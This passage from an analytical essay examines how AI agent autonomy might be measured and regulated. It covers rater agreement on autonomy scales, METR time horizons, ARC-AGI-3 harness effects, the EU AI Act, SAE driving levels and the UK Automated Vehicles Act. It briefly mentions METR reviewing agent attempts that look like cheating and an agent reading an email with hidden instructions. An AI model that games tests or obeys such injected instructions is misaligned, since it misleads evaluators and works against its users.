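| Human in the loop | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 | 84% |
| Environment | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Observability | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 | 74% |
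| Actions | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 | 78% |

Raters agreed least on actions, meaning what a system can do. Cihon and colleagues attribute this to the code, because developers can give an agent abilities through custom tools or other frameworks, and AutoGen's own settings don't show all of them. The scoring rule also assigns an application the "higher" level unless its developer has switched code execution off. A rater therefore has to notice that code execution is missing, and then decide whether a custom tool elsewhere in the project serves the same purpose.

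The other likely reason is how kappa corrects for chance agreement, though Cihon and colleagues don't discuss this. Eight of the ten applications share the top level for actions, which makes chance agreement about $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Rearranging the kappa formula gives an observed agreement of $\bar{P} = 0.68 + 0.30 \times 0.32$, or roughly 78%. The last column of the table gives the same estimate for each attribute. The estimates are rough because they use the consensus scores in place of the individual ratings, but they suggest that the raters matched on actions about as often as on orchestration, which has more than twice the kappa.

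The actions scale still has a problem. Kappa is low because the raters couldn't reliably identify the few applications that differed from the rest, and a scale should help them do that. The remedy may be a different sample or finer levels at the top, rather than a clearer definition of an action. The scale won't help anyone compare agents that can run code if most of them get the same score.

Skew in the ratings seems to have inflated the reported overall kappa of 0.64, since the kappas for the five attributes average only 0.54. Pooling the attributes spreads the ratings more evenly over the three levels, which lowers chance agreement to about 0.38. The estimated raw agreement then gives a kappa near 0.66, close to the reported figure. Part of the overall score probably reflects the raters' shared knowledge that actions tend to be high and observability low. The kappas for single attributes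 are a better guide to whether a definition works.

When scoring observability, the raters struggled to separate logs that help a developer find bugs from information that lets a user see what the agent is doing. The direction of the scale is also confusing, because a visible agent scores low. Cihon and colleagues themselves write that no application scored low on observability, but their results table shows five low scores and no high ones.

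Even human in the loop, with a kappa of 0.65, seems hard to score in some cases. The researchers describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in which only one sub-agent involves a person. Their rule puts such systems at the middle level, but the consensus scores put Dream Team at the higher level and GraphRAG at the lower. The rule doesn't account for the person's role, which may be a fallback in one application and the main source of input in the other. The researchers also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, which can't be determined from their levels.

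### What ten applications can't show

Cihon and colleagues' ranking of the attributes could easily change in another sample, especially the order of the top three, because with only ten systems a single vote can change kappa considerably. The figures for actions imply that the raters split on about four systems. A typical pattern with four splits gives a kappa of 0.32, and changing one vote to make a split unanimous would raise it to 0.44. *Beyond Training* (2026), in which two raters scored seven ways of governing AI systems on a four-point scale, reports that agreement on one more item would have raised its weighted kappa from 0.74 to 0.87.

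All ten applications are open-source projects built on one framework, so the study can't show whether raters would agree about commercial products, whose code they usually can't see. Some of the ten, such as AutoGen Studio, are platforms for building agents with different degrees of autonomy, and a single score for a platform doesn't reflect that range.

Other limits would remain even with a thousand applications. Source code doesn't show how an agent behaves when something unexpected happens, whether its users read what they approve, or whether other software adds a review step. Cihon and colleagues left out attributes that depend on the model or the deployment, including how specific the agent's goals are and what it falls back on when it fails. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, but think it misses the interactions that determine the user's role.

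The method does suit one need of lawmakers well, because a developer can know the scores before anyone runs the agent. It also showed that most developers kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, although one, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protected container. A rule about the defaults in popular frameworks might therefore affect more agents than a rule aimed at each application.

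### Larger tests of agreement in 2026

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a larger test by one of the same researchers, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published through the Model Context Protocol. A language model sorted them into tools that perceive, reason or act on the world. As a check, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labeled 100 tools. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.7, far above the 0.30 for actions in AutoGen applications. Judging one tool is easier than judging everything an application might do, and the three types are also more evenly mixed, with half of the tools for perception and about a third for action.

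That label was reliable enough for Stein to measure a trend, with tools that act rising from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Raters agreed less on the other labels. Kappa was 0.3 among six experts on whether a tool works in a narrow setting or gives access to an open one, such as the whole web, and 0.32 on the kind of work the tool supports. Stein also holds that an agent's autonomy depends on how it is configured, not on its tools, so even the reliable label measures reach rather than autonomy and is closer to Google's "powers" than to an autonomy scale.

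The study *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) came closer to grading autonomy in action. Two of its authors independently rated how much each of 20 participants had delegated, on a five-level scale. They chose the same level only half the time but never differed by more than one level. Their quadratically weighted kappa was 0.65, which means a one-level disagreement counted a sixteenth as much as a four-level one. That weighting is reasonable for research into broad patterns, but a statutory threshold applies equally to everyone past it, however narrowly.

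Even so, the result is better for lawmakers than 50% agreement suggests. The coders disagreed on the level of ten of the 20 sessions. If those disputes were spread evenly across the four boundaries of the five-level scale, a legal threshold at any one boundary would have divided the coders on only two or three sessions, about one in eight. Courts already accept more disagreement than that. Disputes would be more common if most agents sat near the threshold, which is likely if developers design their products to stay just below it.

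*You Shall Not Pass!*, the survey of Microsoft developers in which the raters agreed almost perfectly, suggests how to write a better scale. It used a fixed sequence of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the developer refuses all AI help and whether the AI needs approval before acting. A rater worked through the tests in order and stopped at the first that applied. Answers that fell between two levels, about 8% of them, got their own label. Most of the scales above instead consist of descriptions that a rater has to match as best they can. Agents would be harder to sort than survey answers, but the method isn't specific to surveys.

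Cihon and colleagues had hoped to try AI judges, which could make ratings much cheaper. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) used them to grade 30 public agent projects on eight levels. The levels measure how soundly an agent is built, such as whether its runs have a limit and its consequential actions are controlled, so a highly autonomous agent could score well. When the judges saw the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same, but when the evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. The choice of evidence therefore affected the results more than inconsistent judging did, and human raters who skim different parts of a large project probably have the same problem. The repeat agreement also overstates the judges' reliability somewhat, because 17 of the 18 projects that received a level received the same one, so Naik and colleagues report a measure that resists skew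 alongside the usual one.

### A tiering scheme for companies

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives companies a way to apply autonomy levels to their own agents. An assessor picks one of Feng and colleagues' five levels and then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including memory, reversibility and authority to act. If any dimension scores 3, or if the user is only an observer, the agent is high-risk and needs controls such as third-party validation. An agent is low-risk only if every dimension scores 1, and most of the remaining agents are medium-risk.

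Taking the highest score avoids the problem with averages, but it assumes that a 3 means the same on every dimension, so long-term memory counts as much as the power to harm a whole enterprise. The rule also magnifies small disagreements. If an assessor had an independent 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each of the twelve dimensions, the chance of at least one wrong 3 would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%.

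Liu and colleagues name subjective scoring as a main limitation and hope that detailed descriptions will reduce it, but they report no test with independent raters. One of their examples shows why they should run one. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, and their rubric gives "full transaction execution authority" a 3. Yet their example of a transaction agent gets a 1 for authority to act, the score for systems that only read or advise. This puts it in the medium-risk tier, while a 3 would have made it high-risk.

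Under ARC, the solo purchasing agent is clearly high-risk because it places orders itself and keeps long-term notes. The approval version has no lasting memory, so its tier probably depends on whether an agent that must wait for approval has authority to execute a transaction. Two careful assessors could disagree on this, and one of them would send the agent for outside validation.

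## Benchmarks as measures of goal complexity and adaptability

The autonomy scales depend on raters, who often disagree. Performance tests need less judgment, because software can usually check whether a system completed a task. Such tests might provide units for measuring two of OpenAI's four components of agency, goal complexity and adaptability. Goal complexity depends partly on how hard a goal would be for a human, and the evaluation group METR measures something close to that in hours. The nearest test of adaptability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games.

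### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long humans typically take on the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the four-step procedure for measuring it.

1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is $(1 \times 2 \times 4)^{1/3} = 2$ hours.
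2. METR puts a model in a harness that gives it tools, then has it attempt each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $t$ gives the formula that METR (2026) uses for any other success rate $p$:

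$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes). If $\beta$ were 0.8, the model would succeed on 66% of one-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be $137 \times 0.25^{1.25}$, or about 24 minutes, and its 99% horizon would be 26 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But a company that lets an agent make payments probably cares more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

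On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. Length leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular model.

### The newest figures

METR published its latest results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, about a tenfold increase each year.

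Estimates of models' time horizons have become less certain as the horizons have grown. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, the upper bound being more than twelve times the lower.

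The intervals widen because METR has too few tasks that recent models fail, and it needs such tasks to find where a curve crosses 50%. If a model solves nearly everything, the crossing point depends on a few very long tasks or lies beyond all of them. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. Small technical choices also matter more. METR (2026) calculated that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

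The remedy is longer tasks, but changing the tasks changes what the benchmark measures. After METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied annual growth from tenfold to seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and considers the new set an improvement worth a small change in the quantity it estimates.

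The November update adds still longer tasks, most with estimated human completion times, and a few tasks that software can't score. In one of these, models had to design tests of AI systems for METR's research. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though staff found none of the designs good enough to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these are closer to the complex goals that people care about, but they again require human raters, whom automatic scoring had replaced.

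### Objections to the hours

Some critics doubt the human completion times on which METR bases its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without treating those times as exact. If METR's estimates were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Counting the attempts in which people failed would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more certain than any single model's score. This is a problem for governance, because thresholds apply to a model's score rather than to the trend.

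A second objection is that hours may not be a unit of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that human time tracks difficulty for AI models well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty doesn't rise evenly with human time, a doubling of the horizon in that range may not reflect the same improvement as a doubling elsewhere. Hours may therefore be closer to an ordinal scale when used to measure a model's ability, even though they are a true unit of human work.

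*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives a reason to expect such unevenness. Some simple spatial or physics puzzles are quick for people but hard for AI models, while other tasks would take people an extremely long time and a model almost none. The paper still credits METR with finding a common measure for very different tasks and a strikingly clear trend. I think that is fair. Human time is an imperfect measure of goal complexity, but it is better than any in OpenAI's 2023 paper.

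The third criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' work with AI. At an 80% success rate, Naam found that the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as roughly 16 and 9 minutes, so the extrapolated ones are around nine and six hours. However, Naam's comparison uses horizons inferred from models' scores on a separate capability index, not ones METR measured.

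METR had already conceded most of this. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and it compares a model to a new hire or freelancer who lacks an established employee's background knowledge. It also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when software scored it. The criticism therefore applies mainly to people who read a horizon as a forecast about jobs, but also to anyone who would use it to grade deployed agents, because their work is less clearly defined.

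### What a horizon leaves out

OpenAI's goal complexity covers both the difficulty and the range of goals a system can achieve, but METR's time horizon measures only difficulty. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single horizon therefore doesn't show the range of goals a model can achieve, which would be the spread of its horizons across domains.

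A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an agent runs. When an agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person, partly because it often writes code in one go and has less to look up. At four times human speed, it would finish a two-hour task in half an hour. Anthropic's turn duration measures the agent's own running time, so a 45-minute turn in Claude Code is not directly comparable to a 45-minute horizon.

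Repeating a task doesn't lengthen a time horizon either. METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. This is sensible for measuring difficulty, but it leaves out harm that grows with repetition. The purchasing agent from earlier sections might place a thousand orders a year, each of which takes an employee five minutes, and its possible harm increases with the number of orders.

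The tests also don't measure consequences or supervision. An agent that wrecks a test environment harms nobody, and a person may take ten seconds to approve a bank transfer, whatever the amount. No user grants approvals during METR's tests. The approval and solo versions of the purchasing agent share a model and an ordering tool, so they would presumably get about the same time horizon in such a test, though only one can spend money without approval.

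### Adaptability in unfamiliar games

ARC Prize, a nonprofit unconnected with the ARC risk framework in the previous section, tests systems on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games without instructions. ARC Prize (2026) designed the games to reward learning during play, efficient exploration and setting goals when the objective isn't clear. People find them easy. The score depends on how many levels a system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

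This measure fits OpenAI's definition of adaptability better than one might expect. A log records the number of actions, so raters have little room to disagree. But the measure also involves setting goals, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put generating one's own goals at the top of their scale for goal complexity. A high score may therefore reflect both adaptability and goal complexity.

Scores rose quickly in 2026, but they depended heavily on the harness around the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that model's results with both harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness,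 published a result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Standard harness | Another harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% (Strands Agents' own) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) |

The model in each row is the same in both columns. If a model works out that a blue tile opens a door, but the harness discards that reasoning and the model hasn't written it down, the model has to work it out again. A test of adaptability is thus partly a test of memory, which Microsoft lists as a separate capability and which a product's developer can switch on or off. GPT-6 Astra's run also cost less with the fuller memory of the Provider Adapter ($19,000) than with the Standard harness ($26,000).

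The harness can change how models rank. The Decoder reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official setup, far below Opus 5. OpenAI then turned on retained reasoning and compaction, and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol solved all six levels of a game where no leading model had got past the first. On that basis OpenAI claimed that Sol beat Opus 5. Strands Agents' result for Opus 5 would put Opus 5 ahead again. Anyone ranking the two models by adaptability would therefore need to say which harness each one used.

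ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, while OpenAI holds that benchmarks never measure only the model. The two organizations are answering different questions. A researcher who wants to know which model learns faster should hold the harness fixed, although even a minimal harness may suit some models better than others. Someone grading a product should use the harness its customers get, since OpenAI's 2023 definition applies to systems. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two harnesses differ by about 37 points.

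Even the best score is limited evidence of how a deployed agent will adapt. ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This approach works because the games have rules to find. OpenAI's own example of adaptability was a customer-service worker handling an unforeseen request, and customers are less consistent than games. A score of 99.9% also leaves almost no room to show that a later system adapts better, a problem METR also had with its software tasks.

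### Environmental complexity

OpenAI's dimension of environmental complexity is how complex the settings are in which a system can succeed. Tests of a setting's complexity are easy to confuse with tests of the agent's performance in it. Lassiter and Bent collect measures of how agents interact with their environments, including a common one for navigation. A trip scores 0 if the agent doesn't reach its goal, and otherwise scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the agent took. An agent that walks 20 meters to a door 10 meters away scores 0.5. The average over all trips measures how efficiently the agent moves through a given building, but not how complex the building is.

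Large collections of benchmarks cover more settings. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard runs agents on nine benchmarks, from web navigation and scientific research to software engineering and customer service. Lassiter and Bent object that these benchmarks measure specific capabilities, such as solving competitive programming problems, and not the components of agenticness. Comparing scores across the nine doesn't isolate the effect of the environment, because the goals change along with the settings. If an agent does well at programming and badly at customer service, the customer service environment may be more complex for it, or it may be worse at that kind of goal.

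To isolate environmental complexity, a tester would have to keep the goal fixed and vary the setting. The purchasing agent could buy the same toner from one catalog, then from twenty suppliers with different checkout pages, and then while two departments disagree about the brand. The drop in its success rate at each step would measure how well it copes with the added complexity. The tester would still need a separate series for each of OpenAI's four signs of a complex setting, and a way to compare the complexity of twenty suppliers with that of a disagreement between departments. No widely used benchmark seems to vary the setting alone. METR's longer tasks and ARC-AGI-3's later games change the goal as well.

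### From a score to a deployed agent

A high capability score may not show that an agent can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its own capability index.

A deployed agent can be more capable than its benchmark score suggests. Before its main tests, METR chooses and adjusts a harness to bring out what a model can do, but a later developer may build a better one. The version of Claude Opus 5 that Strands Agents tested scored far higher than the model's official 30.16%. A score from one harness is evidence of what a model might achieve with another, but that evidence is weaker the more the harnesses differ in memory and tools.

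Timing is also a problem, because a METR evaluation takes about a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks, and METR can't promise to test every model. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. A company that builds on one of these models would have no published time horizon on launch day, and one for the bare model would be a poor measure of the company's product anyway.

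The company with the purchasing agent could use METR's method to estimate a time horizon for its deployed system, in a unit its managers understand. It could time its own staff on real orders, run the agent on the same orders with its actual harness and permissions, and fit the curve. But if nearly every order takes an employee about five minutes, the orders would vary too little in length to fit the curve well. The company would then learn more from counting the agent's wrong orders and recording what each mistake cost.

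## Autonomy as a defined term in law

Legislators already use the term "autonomy" without a way to measure it. The EU AI Act includes it in its definition of an AI system, in a sense that almost any AI system satisfies. A British statute on self-driving vehicles makes autonomy depend on two observable facts.

### Autonomy without a level

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The definition does not specify these levels. Under Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, these systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement."

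The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) show how low this threshold is. They exclude systems that people operate entirely by hand, but a system that needs a person to supply its input still qualifies if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly. An email spam filter, one of the Commission's examples of an AI system, meets the threshold, as do both versions of the purchasing agent.

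The Commission describes the two ends of the range, fully manual operation and operation without any human involvement, but no points in between. Even the minimum varies slightly, from "some degree" of independence in the recital to "some reasonable degree" in the guidelines. This difference will seldom matter, because the definition separates AI from ordinary software mainly by another element, the capacity to infer. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. A legal commentary, Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, calls the definition opaque and says the Commission's guidance makes it even less clear.

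California's statutory definition of artificial intelligence refers to a system that varies in its level of autonomy, but does not specify a level. Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. Its working definition, which *Towards Agentic AI Governance* quotes, describes agents as usually having "some degree of independent planning and action taking" over several steps. The definition does not set out levels of independence, and the framework acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

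Guidance from the US standards agency NIST came closer to a scale in 2005. As Cihon and colleagues report, it defines a system as fully autonomous if people expect it to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention. It distinguishes lower levels by factors including "mission complexity and environmental difficulty." Two of OpenAI's four components, goal complexity and environmental complexity, are close to those factors, so this way of grading autonomy is at least 18 years older than OpenAI's paper. The phrase "within a defined scope" is more useful to a lawyer than the levels are, because it ties the claim of autonomy to a particular job.

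### How EU law reaches agents

The AI Act has no category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, call this a deliberate choice, since a definition that doesn't depend on a system's architecture needs fewer updates. The European Commission takes the same position in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an official answer to a frequent question. It says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are sufficient to cover agents, but calls its views "only preliminary." The law firm ECIJA reported the answer in May 2026 in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (RIA is the Spanish abbreviation for the Act).

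The Act's requirements for an agent depend mostly on its use. Nannini and colleagues classify an agent that screens job applications as high-risk. In their mapping, a coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software on its own faces mainly transparency rules, plus product-security law if its code ends up in a product, even though it may act far more independently than the screening agent. They conclude that three variables determine an agent's legal position: the domain it works in, the outside actions it takes, and whose rights those actions affect.

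Under the EU AI Act, the level of autonomy matters in two places. Article 14 requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be commensurate with the system's level of autonomy, risks and context. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the training-compute threshold. In its answer on agents, the Commission says that a model's autonomy or tool use can be "decisive" in that designation. In both cases autonomy is one of several factors to weigh, and the Act sets no level of autonomy at which the result changes.

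Technical standards could supply such values. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft standard on risk management requires companies to take a system's autonomy into account when they identify its risks. They use "full autonomy" to mean the fifth level of automation in ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms, in which a system performs its whole job without people. They do not use it to mean a system that can change its own goals or intended domain without outside control, which they consider science fiction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put generating one's own goals at the top of their scale for goal complexity, so "level 5 agent" could mean either kind of system.

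### Six levels of driving automation

Road vehicles are the main case in which the law has a workable definition of something like independent execution. The engineering body SAE International first published its levels of driving automation, known as J3016, in 2014. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). The levels divide up what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road.

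| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if something goes wrong | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver, with the system doing one of the two | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, after an alert or an obvious malfunction | Defined conditions |
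| 4 | System | System | System | Defined conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever humans can drive |

The driver of a level 2 car must supervise constantly, even if the car can hold its lane and its distance for an hour without help. The driver of a level 3 car may stop supervising but must be ready to drive when the car signals. If a sensor fails, the driver of a level 3 car must take over, while a level 4 car must bring itself to a safe state, for example by pulling over. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in where the system works. A level 4 taxi might be confined to one city, while a level 5 car has no such limit.

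As in *You Shall Not Pass!*, a rater can assign a level by answering a short series of yes-or-no questions, none of which is about how well the system drives. The 2021 edition includes a flow diagram for this.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases its levels on the role each party is expected to play, "based on the design of the driving automation system," and not on what the party actually does. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, and the feature is still level 1. The 2026 edition repeats the point and adds that the document is not a safety standard. The levels therefore don't measure quality. A level 4 system can be bad, and a very good system can be level 2 because its maker still wants the driver to watch the road.

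Manufacturers have a lot of control over their vehicles' automation levels. According to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, the US government told manufacturers in its 2016 policy to determine their own vehicles' levels under SAE's definitions. The road safety agency NHTSA would review the designations and tell a manufacturer if it disagreed. A manufacturer that wanted the driver to stay responsible could design for level 2.

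The level also applies to the feature in use, not to the whole car. One car might have a level 2 feature for city streets and a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams, so its level changes when the driver switches between them. This approach would suit agents well, because a coding agent could be at one level when it asks before each change and at another in an automatic mode, without anyone having to grade the whole product.

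SAE has had to revise the scheme repeatedly. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the main change that year was clearer language on the difference between levels 3 and 4. In the September 2026 edition, SAE replaced the levels' short names, such as "Partial Driving Automation," with longer descriptions and warned in capital letters that these are not the definitions.

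### What "autonomously" means in the UK Act

The 2021 edition of J3016 lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" among its deprecated terms, which it discourages people from using. The UK Parliament used both in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, but gave them definitions of its own. A vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if it meets two conditions:

1. Someone designed or adapted it with the intention that one of its features will allow it to travel autonomously.
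2. It is capable of doing so, by means of that feature, safely and legally.

A vehicle travels "autonomously" if two facts are true at the same time:

1. It is "being controlled not by an individual but by equipment of the vehicle."
2. No individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle."

"Control" means control of the vehicle's motion. The definition of "autonomously" has no degrees, and its boundary seems to fall between SAE's levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car whose driver is watching the road fails the second part of the definition. A level 3 car probably passes, because its user has to respond to an alert but doesn't have to watch the road.

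The Act and J3016 can still classify the same journey differently. Suppose the driver of a level 2 car falls asleep on the motorway. Under J3016, the feature remains level 2. On a literal reading of the Act, the car is traveling autonomously, because its equipment controls the motion and nobody is monitoring. But it fails the self-driving test, because its maker never intended it to travel that way. The Act needs both criteria, the maker's intention and how the car actually travels, because each covers a case that the other would get wrong.

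Parliament also defined autonomy separately from performance, whereas OpenAI's definition of independent execution combines the two. Under the Act, a car that swerves into a hedge with nobody watching has traveled autonomously, and whether it traveled safely is a separate question.

The second condition of the test is vague. "Safely" means to "an acceptably safe standard," and "legally" means with "an acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* leaves what counts as acceptable to a statement of safety principles. Under section 2, the Secretary of State must first consult organizations that represent vehicle businesses, road users and road safety, and the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an overview by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, describes the benchmark as being at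 least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Whether a vehicle passes the test depends on the location and circumstances of its intended travel, so section 44 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* refers to "authorised locations and circumstances" for each feature.

Section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in the vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorized feature is engaged. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge commits no offense arising from the way the vehicle drives, so legal responsibility changes once the car is traveling autonomously.

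Courts have had little chance to test any of this. According to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, the provisions were not yet in force a year after the Act passed.

### What a car has and a general agent lacks

These definitions work because driving is a single task. SAE International (2016) excludes strategic decisions, such as whether, when and where to travel, from the driving task, so the passenger picks the destination and the car handles the motion. The purchasing agent makes the kind of decisions SAE excluded, such as which supplier to use and whether to accept a substitute. A general assistant may go from writing a letter to reorganizing a hard drive within an hour. The Act can define control as control of the vehicle's motion, but a drafter defining control of the assistant would first have to specify what there is to control.

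In driving, a regulator can also authorize a feature for a specified domain, such as motorways in daylight below a certain speed, and the car can usually detect when it is leaving that domain. A deployer could similarly list the websites and accounts an agent may use. But an agent that opens an email containing hidden instructions is still within its listed domain, and it has no signal as clear as the end of a motorway that conditions have changed.

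The car also has a known person to fall back on, sitting inside it. An agent's user may have started a job and gone home, or a program may have started the job with no user at all. Even if someone is watching, "immediate intervention" means something different for an agent, because a person has a second or two to grab a steering wheel but no time to recall an email. If nobody responds, a car can stop, which is a fairly good default. Stopping an agent halfway through replacing a customer database could leave the company with neither the old database nor the new one.

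Narrow agents are much more like cars. The solo version of the purchasing agent has one task, a limit of $500 an order, and employees who answer its questions. If the company also fixed a list of suppliers and named one employee as the contact, a statute on purchasing agents could probably copy the structure of the British Act, but a statute on AI agents in general could not.

### Four draft clauses

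Suppose a legislature tried anyway, and wrote one sentence for each of four dimensions from the companies' documents.

| Dimension | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Goal complexity | This Act applies to an AI system that can complete, without help, at least half of a set of tasks that take a qualified professional eight hours. |
| Adaptability | This Act applies to an AI system that can pursue its objectives in circumstances that its developer did not foresee. |
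| Independent execution | An AI system acts autonomously when its action takes effect before any individual has approved it. |
| Limited powers | A deployer must list the actions that its AI system may take without an individual's approval, and must prevent it from taking any others. |

**Goal complexity.** This clause has a number in it, and a regulator could borrow METR's method to apply it. The regulator would still need to know which tasks, which professionals, which harness, and how sure the estimate has to be. Take a model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours, roughly METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as in the earlier GPT-5 example ($\beta = 0.8$), then on eight-hour tasks it is

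$$P(8) = \frac{1}{1 + (8/12)^{0.8}} \approx 0.58$$

and the law applies. METR's interval for that model began at 5.3 hours, which would give a success rate of 42%, and then the law doesn't apply. A company with expert witnesses could argue for either. The threshold would also age quickly. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models go from one hour to eight in about 11 months, which is less time than many legislatures need to pass a bill.

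Like METR's horizon, the clause does not account for the range of goals a system can pursue. Whether the clause covered a system that could do only eight-hour programming tasks would depend on how many programming tasks were in the set.

To judge a system's adaptability, a court would need evidence of what the developer foresaw. That would reward the wrong behavior, because a developer who planned carefully and wrote down hundreds of unusual situations would have a legally less adaptable system than one who planned for nothing. A regulator could instead test the system on unfamiliar tasks, such as those in ARC-AGI-3, but would then have to choose the harness, which can greatly change the score.

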